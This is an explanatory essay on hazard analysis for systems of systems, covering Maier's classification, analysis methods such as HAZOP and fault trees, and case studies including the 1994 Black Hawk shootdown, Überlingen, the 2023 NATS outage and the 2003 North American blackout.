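# Hazard analysis for systems of systems and its use for interacting AI agents

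## Systems of systems, emergent behavior and hazard analysis

A system of systems is a set of systems that each work independently and have their own managers, and that together do something none of them does alone. Engineers call the member systems constituents. A national air defense network is a standard example. Its radars, missile batteries, fighter aircraft and command posts often belong to different military services, and each is useful by itself, but together they defend a region. The Internet is another standard example.

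Hazard analysis is the search for the conditions under which a system could cause harm, ideally before any harm occurs. Engineers developed many of its methods for a single product with a single responsible owner, such as a chemical plant or an aircraft. These methods apply less easily where harm can come from interactions between systems that nobody runs as a whole. Defense, aviation and infrastructure engineers have worked on this problem for some time. It now also arises when different organizations connect their AI agents, which are language models with software that lets them plan, act through tools, observe the result and repeat.

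### What makes a set of systems a system of systems

Taken literally, the term rules out almost nothing. A personal computer has a disk drive, a monitor and a processor, each of which is a system too, so by the dictionary the computer is a system of systems. Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, used that example to argue for a narrower meaning, and later writers mostly start from his paper. Sage and Cuppan (2001), in *On the Systems Engineering and Management of Systems of Systems and Federations of Systems*, credit him with five characteristics:

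- Operational independence: each constituent can do useful work by itself if someone takes the whole apart.
- Managerial independence: each constituent really does run by itself. Its owner acquires it and keeps it going for purposes of the owner's own.
- Geographic distribution: the constituents are often far apart and exchange mainly information, seldom much matter or energy.
- Emergent behavior: the whole performs functions that reside in no single constituent.
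- Evolutionary development: the whole is never finished, and functions come, go and change as experience with it grows.

For Maier, only the two kinds of independence decide whether something is a system of systems. He judges a classification by whether it changes what a designer has to do, and distance mostly doesn't. If an air defense network with one purchasing authority and one commander is spread over hundreds of square miles instead of a single warship, the links between its parts are slower and carry less data, but the design job stays much the same. If the network stays on one ship but is divided among independent owners, the designer can no longer tell anyone what to build or how to run it, and can design little except the interfaces, the defined channels through which constituents pass data, commands or responses to one another. Maier repeats an older rule of thumb that the greatest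 leverage and the greatest dangers in designing a system both lie at the interfaces.

His other argument comes from projects that have one kind of independence without the other. Separate national agencies built the International Space Station, so its parts had independent managers, but most of those parts could do little or nothing on their own. The whole assembly depended on one Russian component to stay in orbit, and NASA had limited influence over whether that component would arrive on time, or at all.

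Emergent behavior cannot serve as a criterion, because on the usual definition every system does something that its components cannot do individually. Evolutionary development looks more like a consequence of independence than a separate trait, since owners who join by choice will keep reconsidering that choice. Sage and Cuppan are looser and accept any system with "all or a majority" of the five characteristics. A geographically dispersed, evolving system with one owner would therefore qualify, since it has three of the five, counting emergence. *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an article in the online Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), follows Maier. His version is more useful for safety purposes because divided ownership leaves no one who could analyze the whole and order changes to it.

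### Who is in charge

Systems of systems differ a good deal in how much authority anyone has over the whole. Engineers now usually distinguish four types.

| Type | Central authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directed | A central manager runs the whole for a set purpose. Constituents can work alone but normally follow orders. | An integrated air defense network |
| Acknowledged | The whole has a manager, objectives and resources, but owners keep control of their constituents and change them by agreement. | The US Ballistic Missile Defense System |
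| Collaborative | A central body works out standards and common purposes but cannot compel anyone. | The Internet |
| Virtual | Nobody manages the whole, and nobody has agreed what it is for. | A national economy |

Maier's paper had only the directed, collaborative and virtual types. The acknowledged type came later, and SEBoK cites a 2008 conference paper by Dahmann and Baldwin on US defense systems for the longer list. The missile defense system is a reasonable but imperfect example of the acknowledged type. *A System of Systems Interface Hazard Analysis Technique* (Redmond, 2007) describes the program as having its own mission and pursuing it partly with established systems, such as the Navy's Aegis, that already had missions of their own.

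Maier warns that people who mistake a collaborative system of systems for a directed one will count on cooperation that does not reliably arrive. He doubts that anyone can induce a member of a collaborative system to act to its own detriment. If a safety fix costs one owner money and protects another owner's customers, a manager can order it in a directed system, but in a collaborative one somebody has to give the first owner a reason to make it.

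Sommerville, in *Refining Maier's classification of systems of systems*, doubts that purely directed systems exist, because management always involves negotiation, even inside one company. He would instead classify systems of systems by governance: a single organization, a voluntary body whose decisions the members agree to treat as binding, or a coalition with no formal body. Safeguards in a coalition are informal; for instance, the managers of a system that supplies a data feed would not change the format without notice. SEBoK adds that real cases mix the types and change type over time (the Internet began as a directed project of the US Defense Department), and that many systems of systems go unrecognized until they become significant for some reason. Until then, they presumably have no hazard analysis.

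### Emergent behavior

For engineering purposes, emergent behavior is behavior of the whole system that comes from interactions among its constituents and that none of them has alone. The definition covers harmful surprises as well as intended benefits, such as missile batteries that can pick the best weapon for each target because they share one picture of the battle.

Some emergent outcomes are predictable. *emergent failure in infrastructure systems*, a document on the website of the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, gives the example of selling a cup of coffee. No single infrastructure system sells coffee, yet anyone can deduce the outcome from the levels below, so calling it emergent may only confuse matters. Some failures, however, cannot be deduced in this way.

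Surprising behavior in a system of systems could often have been worked out in advance. Maier reports that TCP/IP, the family of protocols that carries Internet traffic, is very prone to collective problems in transmission and routing, and that engineers have had to choose its parameters carefully to keep the network from collapsing. The rules that each machine follows are public, so a person with enough patience or a decent model can calculate what a great many such machines will do together. The usual obstacle is effort. SEBoK attributes the difficulty to the time and resources needed to follow every thread of logic through the combined functions of several large systems.

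Other behavior cannot be predicted from the specifications, however long anyone studies them. The planners of the World Wide Web meant it for exchanging scientific data, but people later used it for commerce, politics and crime. These uses depended on what users decided to do, which no one could have inferred from the standards for naming and linking documents. In a safety setting, the missing facts might be that operators will come to trust a data feed its supplier never meant for them, or that an owner will rewrite some software next year.

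When all the facts are documented, more work or a better method of analysis will help. When they are not, someone has to watch the combined system run, or simulate it under assumptions about what people will do, and accept some doubt about the result. These cases are hard to tell apart in practice, because before an accident nobody can be sure which one applies, and afterwards nearly everything looks derivable from the documents. Redmond holds that analysts cannot determine the hazards tied to emergent behavior until the systems are actually connected, which is a late stage to find them.

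### Losses, hazards and three ways to look for them

A loss, which US defense texts call a mishap, is the harm itself, such as a death, a wrecked aircraft or a blackout. A hazard is a condition that can lead to a loss. Redmond, who works from the US military's safety standard MIL-STD-882D, illustrates the term with golf. A golfer calls the bunker the hazard, but to a safety engineer the hazard is that the ball lies close enough to tempt the player to hit over the bunker and a strong headwind will drop it short.

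The distinction matters for mitigation. A reactor can melt down because its control rods or coolant pumps fail, and engineers make a meltdown less likely by working on the rods or the pumps. They therefore usually assign a risk, meaning probability combined with severity, to each hazard. The risk that remains after analysis and mitigation, including the risk from hazards that nobody found, is called residual risk, and someone with authority has to accept it.

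In a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, people from several disciplines review a design together. They go through its parameters one at a time and apply guide words, which are prompts such as "none", "more" or "reverse". Each combination of a guide word and a parameter gives a deviation. For example, "none" applied to coolant flow gives "no flow", and the team asks what effects that would have. For software and interfaces, Redmond lists guide words that suit messages, such as "omission", "late" and "subtle incorrect" (a wrong value that nobody can detect). The method is systematic but slow. It does not consider several failures at once, and the team misses hazards if it chooses guide words poorly.

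Fault tree analysis works backwards from a loss to the combinations of events that could cause it, and then to the causes of those events, in as much detail as is useful. Suppose a loss occurs if failures A and B happen together, or if C and D do. To prevent the loss, the engineer has to prevent at least one failure in each pair. Engineers can also use the tree to estimate the probability of the loss. If each failure has a 1 in 100 chance of happening on a given mission, and all four are independent, each pair has a 1 in 10,000 chance and the loss has a chance of about 2 in 10,000. If A and B share a power supply, they are not independent, and this estimate may be far too low.

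Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) works in the opposite direction, from the parts to the whole system. The analyst lists the parts, writes down every way each can fail (a valve can stick open, stick shut or leak) and traces what each failure would do to neighboring parts and to the whole. This covers the parts well but takes much work on failures that turn out to be harmless. Because each entry starts with a failed part, FMEA is of little use when harm arises while all the parts work as specified.

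### The observer and the destroyer

Redmond's smallest example has two constituents. A forward observer, such as an airborne warning and control aircraft, sends target positions to a destroyer armed with Tomahawk missiles.

Suppose that separate teams analyze the destroyer and the aircraft. The destroyer's team wants to prevent a missile from striking civilians or friendly forces, and would use a fault tree to trace that loss to events on board, such as an operator selecting the wrong target or a computer corrupting the coordinates. The aircraft fires no missiles, so its team would probably classify a wrong position report as poor performance. Even if neither team makes a mistake, once the navy connects the two, the aircraft can report a wrong position, the destroyer's crew and computers can handle it exactly as designed, and the missile can strike civilians or friendly forces.

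The destroyer could always have hit the wrong target, but the connection added a new way for that to happen, one not attributable to either constituent alone. Redmond calls this an emergent hazard and divides such hazards into several classes by how they arise.

A careful destroyer team would include "wrong target data received" at the edge of its fault tree. But the team cannot say what causes that event or how likely it is without help from the aircraft's owner, and its answer would hold only for that aircraft. A HAZOP team that applied "subtle incorrect" to the target message would find the hazard in minutes, provided some team had the message in its remit. The gap is therefore less in the techniques than in who applies them, and to what. Barnatt and Jack (2018), in *Safety analysis in a modern railway setting*, describe a similar practice in railways. They report that the industry traditionally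 accepted systems one at a time, and they doubt that the interaction between a new system and its surroundings gets enough attention.

Redmond generalizes the example in the language of sets:

{losses of the whole} = union of {losses of each constituent}

{hazards of the whole} ≠ union of {hazards of each constituent}

He reasons that connecting systems adds no new kind of loss, because it adds no new source of energy, although a loss that was nearly impossible in one system may become much more probable. The equation for losses depends on his view of a loss as energy that escapes control. That view suits weapons and reactors, but it suits a blackout across several connected grids less well, because no grid could have had that blackout by itself. The inequality for hazards does not depend on the energy argument.

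### Does the category need its own methods?

Redmond concludes that established techniques are inadequate for systems of systems. He finds that four of the eight steps in the military safety process need new procedures: identifying hazards, assessing their risk, accepting the residual risk, and tracking hazards as the system changes. His objection is largely to the labor involved. He grants that engineers could run a HAZOP on a system of systems by hand, but it would take a very long time, and they would have to analyze each configuration separately. The analysis would probably still be incomplete, so whoever accepts the residual risk would have to estimate its size.

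Other researchers see no benefit in separate methods for systems of systems. According to *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?* (Rae and Alexander, 2011), they hold that all safety analysis should be socio-technical, covering people and organizations as well as equipment. Methods with that scope already exist, such as System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which looks for control actions that would be unsafe in some context, whether or not any part has failed. In these researchers' view, the observer and the destroyer are one system, and the analysts drew its boundary in the wrong place.

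Rae and Alexander think these critics are right to question the distinction but would keep a narrower version of it. They identify a range of circumstances in which existing techniques, including socio-technical ones, are unreliable at finding certain types of hazard. Those circumstances make up only part of what people call systems of systems, so the label alone is a poor guide to when an engineer should use a new technique. Rae and Alexander expect broad use of new techniques to be counterproductive until it is clear where they work best. They recommend cautious investment, with a strong focus on measuring the costs and benefits of new methods.

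Rae and Alexander's position seems the better one. Redrawing the boundary works well in a directed system, where a commander can put the aircraft and the destroyer under one analysis. In a collaborative or virtual system, nobody can order the other owner to open its files, so a method that needs them will stall even if it is socio-technical. Still, the evidence for a separate approach was thin in 2011. Rae and Alexander support their claim with observations of difficulties in organizations that already had several interacting equipment programs, which show that there is a problem. To show that a new technique solves it, someone would have to run it beside a competent HAZOP with an equally wide remit and count the hazards each one found and the hours each one took.

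## Accidents between separately run systems in defense and air traffic

The observer and the destroyer are hypothetical, but real accidents have happened in much the same way. Official investigators have reconstructed four events in detail: the shootdown of two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, the Patriot missile losses of 2003, the mid-air collision over Überlingen in southern Germany in 2002, and the failure of UK flight-plan processing in August 2023. People died in the first three events, and the fourth stranded hundreds of thousands of travelers but hurt nobody.

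### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

To protect the Kurds in northern Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition kept Iraqi aircraft out of the airspace north of the 36th parallel. On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling this no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the audit agency of the US Congress, examines the military's investigations of the shootdown and corrects them on a few points.

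The helicopters belonged to an Army detachment that carried officials and supplies for the coalition's ground headquarters. The Air Force owned the fighters and the AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew tracked and directed coalition flights. An air component ran daily flight operations. It had full operational control of the Air Force aircraft but only tactical control of the helicopters. The two chains of command met at the head of the whole task force, so this was formally close to a directed system of systems.

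That morning the Black Hawks checked in with the AWACS, landed at the border town of Zakhu, and then left for Irbil, deep inside the zone. The F-15s arrived to sweep the area for hostile aircraft. Standing orders barred other aircraft from entering before the sweep, but the helicopters had an official exemption because they flew to Zakhu so often. Nobody had told the fighter pilots about the exemption, and the day's flight schedule gave the helicopters' flying times only as "as required".

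The F-15 pilots picked up slow, low-flying contacts on radar and reported them twice to the AWACS. Electronic interrogation produced no steady friendly reply, so each pilot made one fast pass to look. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters. The Black Hawks had fuel tanks mounted on stub wings, where Hinds carry weapons. He asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "Tally two", which he later said meant only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then fired one missile.

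### What the AWACS crew knew

Redmond uses the shootdown as a real case of a hazard that crosses an interface, but his account contradicts itself. He first writes that the AWACS correctly identified the helicopters as friendly, but that this identification did not reach the fighters. A paragraph later, he writes that the AWACS misidentified the contact.

Neither version matches the official findings. The accident board's president, whose opinion GAO reprints, wrote that the controllers knew the Black Hawks had left Zakhu and were heading east into the zone. The controllers also had electronic data showing friendly aircraft near the contacts the F-15s were reporting. The president found no evidence that they were aware of these data, recognized them or acted on them. They never told the fighters that friendly aircraft were nearby.

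The AWACS began to receive and display intermittent identification signals from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown. The signals became more frequent, then continued without a break for two minutes. The fighters and helicopters appeared too close together for the crew to tell them apart only in the last two minutes.

The AWACS crew sent the fighters no identity for the helicopters, which in HAZOP terms is an "omission" rather than a wrong or garbled message. A check on the accuracy of AWACS reports would therefore have caught nothing, but a rule that fighter pilots may not treat the controllers' silence as "no friendly aircraft here" might have saved the helicopters.

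### Codes and radios

Military aircraft identify one another by sending a coded radio query, which a transponder on the other aircraft answers automatically. Coalition aircraft used several modes, and the simplest, Mode I, had one code for inside the no-fly zone and another for outside. The Black Hawks were still transmitting the outside code. Other Black Hawk pilots told investigators that they routinely did this and that no one had ever told them it was wrong.

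The board's president blamed this code for the lack of a Mode I reply, but GAO rejected that conclusion. An Air Force task force had analyzed the settings the lead pilot described and found that, on two of his four attempts, his equipment should have displayed any Mode I or Mode II reply, whatever the code. The helicopters were transmitting the correct Mode II code, and the AWACS was receiving both modes at the time. The secure Mode IV query gave the lead pilot a friendly response for about a second on the first try and nothing afterwards. Tests on the surviving equipment did not explain why. The wrong code reflected a real difference between the two organizations' practices, but it was probably not why the fighter pilots failed to identify the helicopters as friendly.

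The radios are a clearer case of two sensible arrangements that were incompatible. Inside the zone, the F-15s used their own frequency and new anti-jamming radios. The Army helicopters lacked these radios, so they stayed on the frequency for aircraft in transit. Leveson, Allen and Storey report in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* that the task force's commander testified that he was briefed on this as a safety measure. It could have worked if the fighter pilots had switched their radios to the ordinary mode. Their orders required them to do so for several other types of aircraft that lacked the new equipment, but did not list the Black Hawk.

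Six months before the accident, Army helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking their radars onto the helicopters, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighter pilots. The Army crews got new radios only after the accident.

### Divided responsibility

One officer on board the AWACS, the air component's representative, could have called off the attack. He was known as the Airborne Command Element. The flying rules required pilots to tell him about any intercept of an unidentified aircraft, but the F-15 pilots did not. He overheard the exchange but did not intervene because he did not think the pilots had committed to an attack yet. He was surprised by how quickly they fired.

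The fighters had no need to hurry, because the helicopters were slow. The air component estimated that the fighters could have returned to Turkey, refueled and still caught them before they crossed the 36th parallel. Some officers suspected that the F-15 pilots rushed partly out of rivalry with F-16 pilots. Two F-16s were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later, and F-16 pilots had made the operation's only previous kill. A week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored an order from the Airborne Command Element to break off another intercept.

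People who have studied the record disagree about how much of the accident to attribute to individuals. The Air Force's special task force concluded that the accident did not point to a larger problem in the service. It attributed the accident partly to the AWACS crew, who gave no accurate picture, and the pilots, who misidentified the target. That conclusion is true but incomplete, because it does not explain why several supposedly separate safeguards all failed within a few minutes, after the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours without a major accident.

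Snook's *Friendly Fire* attributes the accident to practical drift, the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Each group adapts its work to the conditions it meets every day, and its shortcuts do no harm as long as the other groups' work stays within the usual range. The way AWACS crews handled helicopters fits this well. The controller for transit flights was supposed to hand an aircraft to the controller for the no-fly zone when it crossed the boundary. Helicopters generally stayed near the edge of the zone, so handing them back and forth looked like wasted effort, and the transit controller kept them. On the day the Black Hawks flew deep into the zone, the no-fly zone controller did not know they were there, and the transit controller believed they were still near the boundary.

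Leveson and colleagues accept that practice drifted, but ask who should have noticed. They attribute the accident to inadequate control at each level, from the pilots up to the task force's commander. Nobody had written a procedure for passing helicopters between controllers. When the operation changed in 1991, the coalition abolished the post that linked the Army's flight planners with the Air Force's, without replacing it. The commander had good reason to think all was well. He flew with an F-16 squadron whose briefings included the helicopters' schedule, and he assumed that every squadron got it, but that squadron's leader had gone out of his way to obtain it.

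The two explanations are mostly compatible but conflict on one detail. Snook attributes the missing handover partly to a broken computer terminal, which forced the two controllers to sit apart. Leveson and colleagues answer that crews did not hand over helicopters even when the controllers sat side by side. They seem right on this point, and it favors their account, since repairing the terminal would not have led crews to hand over helicopters.

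If each system had been analyzed separately, an Army analysis would have put hostile fire and mountains at the top of its list. It might have rated a wrong Mode I code as minor, because nobody had ever objected to it. An Air Force analysis of the F-15 would certainly have listed an attack on a friendly aircraft, and would have counted electronic identification, the AWACS, the flight schedule and a visual check as barriers against it. But the first three depended on information from the Army or on how another crew handled it, and the visual check depended on training photographs that the Army had taken from the ground. Analysts of the AWACS, like the observer's team in the destroyer example, could have treated a missing advisory as poor service.

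Within a day of the shootdown, the commanders had started adding flight times for the helicopters to the schedule, giving the helicopters radios that could reach the fighters, and painting white stripes on their rotor blades. None of these changes required new technology, and a joint analysis could have identified them all in 1993, when the helicopter crews were already complaining.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

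Patriot, a ground-based US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, twice destroyed friendly aircraft in the opening weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. On March 23, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot. Between these events, a US F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot battery's radar after his instruments showed that a hostile radar was tracking him.

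A British board of inquiry investigated the Tornado accident. The Royal Air Force aircraft was descending toward its base when a US Army Patriot battery, deployed to protect ground troops from missiles, fired on it. Patriot's computer classifies objects its radar detects partly by how they fly, and the Tornado's descent met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Patriot's interrogator queried the aircraft and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether a missile was coming at them, and they fired in self-defense.

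The board found that the classification criteria were far too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just the threat that Iraq posed. Broad criteria are understandable for a battery considered by itself, since a missed missile can kill the crew while a false alarm wastes some ammunition. They become a poor choice when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby, and the number of those aircraft depends on other organizations.

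The board thought the Tornado did not answer the battery's encrypted identification query because its transponder had probably stopped working. The battery was also meant to use a simpler, unencrypted mode, but it had not loaded the codes. Some of its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters through a neighboring unit and lacked the wider air picture, which might have shown a Tornado returning home.

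The US Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory committee, reported in 2005 on Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It criticized the poor performance of the encrypted identification mode, which training exercises had already revealed. It found that the many radars and command posts in the theater did not share one picture of the air, although people tended to assume that they did. It also objected to Patriot's largely automatic operation and to the Army's training of operators to trust the software, an approach suited to defending against a heavy missile attack.

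Iraq fired few missiles. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, or more than 4,500 friendly flights for every missile engaged. If identification and classification together went wrong on one flight in 10,000, a test program could easily miss the error, yet it would produce about four false targets over 41,000 sorties. The error rate depends on Patriot and the transponders, but the air campaign's planners set the number of flights exposed to it, so an analyst who studied only the battery could not have estimated how many false targets to expect.

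Separate analyses would also have found the individual failures in this accident. The Tornado's owners could have listed "transponder fails", and would probably have relied on agreed routes and heights to keep the aircraft safe. The battery's owners could have listed "friendly aircraft classified as missile", and would have relied on the transponder. Each had reason to tolerate its own weakness because the other side had a safeguard.

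### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided above Überlingen, near Lake Constance, killing all 71 people aboard. Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, published their report in 2004.

Several organizations shared responsibility for keeping the aircraft apart. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, controlled traffic in that part of German airspace from Zurich. Each airline operated its own aircraft and wrote its own operating manuals. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that works without ground equipment. TCAS units on two converging aircraft query each other's transponders and, if a collision threatens, coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend.

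Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on crossing paths. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was advising a climb, but the controller repeated his instruction and the crew kept descending. Both aircraft were therefore descending when they collided, 43 seconds after the controller's first instruction.

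The controller did not know what TCAS had advised, because the system sent nothing to the ground. As far as he could tell, the Tupolev was descending as he had asked and the conflict was over. The Boeing's crew reported their descent by radio, but he did not take it in. He was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and was also handling a late flight into another airport.

Both TCAS units worked as designed. Their advice was complementary, and it would have separated the aircraft if both crews had followed it. What the designers had taken for granted was that both crews would do so. The BFU found that the rules on this point were incomplete and partly contradictory, from the international regulations down to the airlines' manuals. Some passages told pilots never to maneuver against a TCAS advisory. The Tupolev's manual treated air traffic control as the more important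 means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an aid. A pilot who had learned the second rule did something quite reasonable in obeying the controller. (Designers later revised the TCAS logic to deal better with an aircraft that moves against its advice.)

This accident also involved many ordinary failures. Maintenance work in Zurich had disabled the visual warning that normally alerts a controller to converging aircraft. The same work had put the main telephone system out of service, and its backup had a fault. Controllers in Karlsruhe, across the border, saw the conflict on their own equipment and tried repeatedly to call Zurich, but could not get through. The single-controller night shift was an example of practical drift, since Skyguide's management had tolerated it for years.

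An analysis of TCAS alone would have found that the two units agreed, and an analysis of air traffic control alone would have found a late but workable instruction. The dangerous combination appears only when an analyst compares the instructions both systems gave in the same half minute and asks which one each crew will obey. The same conflict had already arisen seventeen months earlier, when two Japan Airlines jets narrowly missed each other after one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

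### A valid flight plan the software could not read

NATS, the company that runs most of the UK's air traffic control, receives its flight plans from Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. On August 28, 2023, the NATS system for processing them shut down, and staff had to enter plans by hand at a fraction of the usual rate. NATS restricted traffic to what its controllers could handle safely. Cancellations and delays affected more than 700,000 passengers, according to the independent review that the UK's aviation regulator commissioned.

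The trouble started with a single flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. A flight plan describes the route partly as a list of named waypoints, and waypoints in different parts of the world can share a name. DVL stands for both Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in northern France, some 4,000 nautical miles apart. The airline's plan was valid, and Eurocontrol correctly accepted it. Eurocontrol then passed it to NATS along with a fuller version of the route, which included waypoints that the airline did not have to list.

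NATS's software had to extract the part of the route that crossed UK airspace. It found the UK entry and exit points in Eurocontrol's fuller version of the route and then looked for them in the airline's original. The exit point was not in the original, so the software checked later waypoints for one that appeared in both versions. It reached DVL, which stood for Deauville, and wrongly matched it to a DVL in the original that stood for Devils Lake. In the resulting route, the aircraft left UK airspace before entering it.

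The software could not interpret this, and its designers had specified that it should stop in such a case, so that no corrupt data could reach a controller's screen. The main computer shut down. The backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and stopped as well, all within about 20 seconds. A backup computer helps if the first one breaks, but not if the software they share cannot handle an input, so a fault tree would count these two shutdowns as one event.

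NATS reported that the system had processed more than 15 million plans before this one. That record gives little evidence of how the system would handle an input that had never occurred.

A conventional analysis of a single constituent had a better chance of catching this event than any of the other three. The flaw was in NATS's own search logic, and a test with two waypoints of the same name would have exposed it. But the tester would have needed to know, from sources outside NATS, that the standards allowed duplicate names and that the two versions of a route could list different points. An analysis of Eurocontrol's system would have found nothing wrong.

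### What broke and what worked as specified

In each of these four accidents, at least one part failed. They therefore don't fully fit what engineers sometimes say about accidents in systems of systems, that every part worked and the whole still failed.

| Event | Faults and departures from the rules | Worked as specified, and still contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Unexplained loss of the Mode IV reply; no warning from the AWACS; pilots did not report the intercept | The helicopters' exemption from the sweep; separate radio frequencies |
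| Tornado, 2003 | Probable transponder failure; identification codes not loaded | Patriot's classification criteria; the crew's right to fire in self-defense |
| Überlingen, 2002 | Telephones and visual alert out of service; late instruction from an overloaded controller | Both TCAS units; the Boeing crew's descent |
| UK flight plans, 2023 | Faulty search logic | The airline's plan; Eurocontrol's conversion; the shutdown of both computers |

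Most of the entries in the middle column are common. Transponders fail, telephones go down for maintenance and crews skip a report, usually without anyone dying. A part-by-part method such as FMEA would find many of these failures but tend to rate them as minor, because the analyst judges the effect on the owner's own system. A failed transponder hardly affects how a Tornado flies, but it becomes deadly near a missile battery whose rules, kept by another organization, treat an unanswered query as grounds to fire.

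FMEA would miss most of the entries in the right-hand column because no part failed. In each event, two owners had made different decisions about the same matter, and each acted on its own. The Army and the Air Force had different ideas of what a helicopter crew should do with its codes and radios, and Patriot's programmers and the Royal Air Force had different ideas of what a descending object was likely to be. At Überlingen, the disagreement was over whose instructions take priority in an emergency, and in the NATS case it was over what a three-letter name referred to.

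The people about to act often lacked information that another organization had. The AWACS had the helicopters' signals, the controllers in Karlsruhe could see the two airliners converging, and the Royal Air Force knew where its Tornado was. Each lacked either a working channel to those people or a clear duty to use it. Seemingly independent safeguards also shared a weakness. The fighter pilots' schedule, radio and identification checks all relied on coordination between two services that had stopped coordinating.

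These four accidents were chosen because they are famous, so they cannot show how common such problems are. Investigators also find missed connections because they look for them, while nobody writes a report when two mismatched procedures meet without causing an accident. The warnings that preceded three of the accidents are better evidence. The Black Hawk crews' complaints, the identification failures in Patriot exercises and the near miss over Japan were all on record before the accidents, so in those cases at least, an analyst could have found part of the hazard.

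## Failures that spread between infrastructure networks

In the shootdowns and the mid-air collision, a few people in one place acted on incompatible information within minutes. Electricity, water, fuel and telephone networks also have separate owners, but a failure in one network can spread to others. In a cascading failure, the loss of one part overloads or disables others, and their loss endangers more parts.

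Failures can spread when load shifts. Electricity flows along every available path between generators and customers, in proportions that physics determines. When a line goes out, its current moves at once to the remaining lines, some of which may belong to another company. Lines already near their limits may then go out too.

Protective devices can also spread a failure. A relay measures current and voltage at one spot and opens a switch when they leave a set range, which protects the equipment from damage. But the relay has no information about the rest of the network, and each disconnection may add to the strain elsewhere.

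*Understanding Emergent Behaviour within the Economic Infrastructure System-of-Systems* (Carhart, Pregnolato and Rosenberg, 2020), a review for the UK's National Infrastructure Commission, describes how a British power failure disrupted the railway. On August 9, 2019, two generating stations lost output after a lightning strike, and the grid's frequency fell from its normal 50 hertz to 48.8. Network companies cut off about 1.1 million customers to rebalance the grid. They kept the railway's supply on, but 29 trains shut themselves down within a fifth of a second of the frequency dropping below 49 hertz. Drivers could restart seven of them. The other 22 had newer software that only a technician could restart, because the manufacturer wanted to stop drivers from resetting a train without knowing what was wrong. The frequency was back to normal in under four minutes, but the rail disruption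 lasted into the next day.

A failure can also disable what people need to repair it. During Superstorm Sandy in 2012, power cuts and storm damage shut refineries that supplied New York, and the resulting fuel shortage made it hard for utility crews to refuel the vehicles they needed to restore power. Some gas-fired power stations had switched to liquid fuel as a precaution, which added to the shortage. About 90 percent of the affected filling stations were outside the areas without power, so a map of the power cuts would not have shown where fuel would run out.

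### North America, August 2003

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power, some for four days. Estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The main official account is the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

The trouble started at FirstEnergy, the company responsible for the grid around Cleveland and Akron, Ohio. At 14:14, the software that alerted its operators to problems stopped working. The operators did not begin to suspect this for more than 90 minutes, according to *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability council. Meanwhile, starting at 15:05, three of the company's high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and went out one after another, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Each loss pushed more current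 onto the remaining lines, which heated them and made them sag. Lower-voltage lines then began to fail as well.

The first of these losses should have been harmless. Grid operators follow a rule that the system must survive the loss of any single element, and that they must make it ready for the next loss within 30 minutes. The Task Force modeled the grid at 15:05 and found that it could withstand any one of more than 800 such events, including the first line's failure. The analysis of single failures was therefore correct, but it relied on operators to notice a failure and respond, perhaps by adjusting generators or cutting off some customers. FirstEnergy's operators did not know they had lost a line.

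Nobody else was in a good position to step in. MISO, the regional coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy's grid, relied partly on out-of-date data. It also lacked the authority it was supposed to have because FirstEnergy had not signed its operating agreement, although the Task Force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway. PJM coordinated a neighboring area, and the two had no joint procedure for handling a danger that one of them saw just inside the other's territory. PJM and another utility, American Electric Power, tried to relieve the lines with a procedure for curtailing power flows, but it could not have solved the problem. Although the grid formally had people in charge, it depended in practice on voluntary cooperation, and the industry's reliability rules became mandatory only after the blackout.

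At 16:05:57, a major line called Sammis-Star disconnected. Its relay opened because the current was high and the voltage low, as they would be during a distant short circuit, although there was none on the line. Northern Ohio then began drawing power by the long route around Lake Erie, and protective equipment disconnected lines and generators along that route. Less than five minutes later, the Northeast had separated from the rest of the eastern grid. Carhart and colleagues count 400 transmission lines and 531 generating units that went out.

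The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* quotes an investigator, Alison Silverstein, who believed that FirstEnergy could have kept the problem local by cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand in northern Ohio. That is about 2.4 percent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually lost. FirstEnergy would have had to black out its own customers, largely for the benefit of people served by other companies. Maier doubted that anyone could count on this kind of sacrifice in a collaborative system. Here, though, those customers would have lost little, since many of them lost power anyway.

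Many backups failed because they shared a weakness with the systems they supported. The Detroit-Windsor road tunnel had four separate power feeds and lost them all. Some organizations had generators for their computers but not for the air conditioning that cooled them. Others kept portable generators at remote sites and could not get them through the traffic. Mobile phone networks worked until their batteries ran down. Checking only whether a backup existed would have missed most of these problems.

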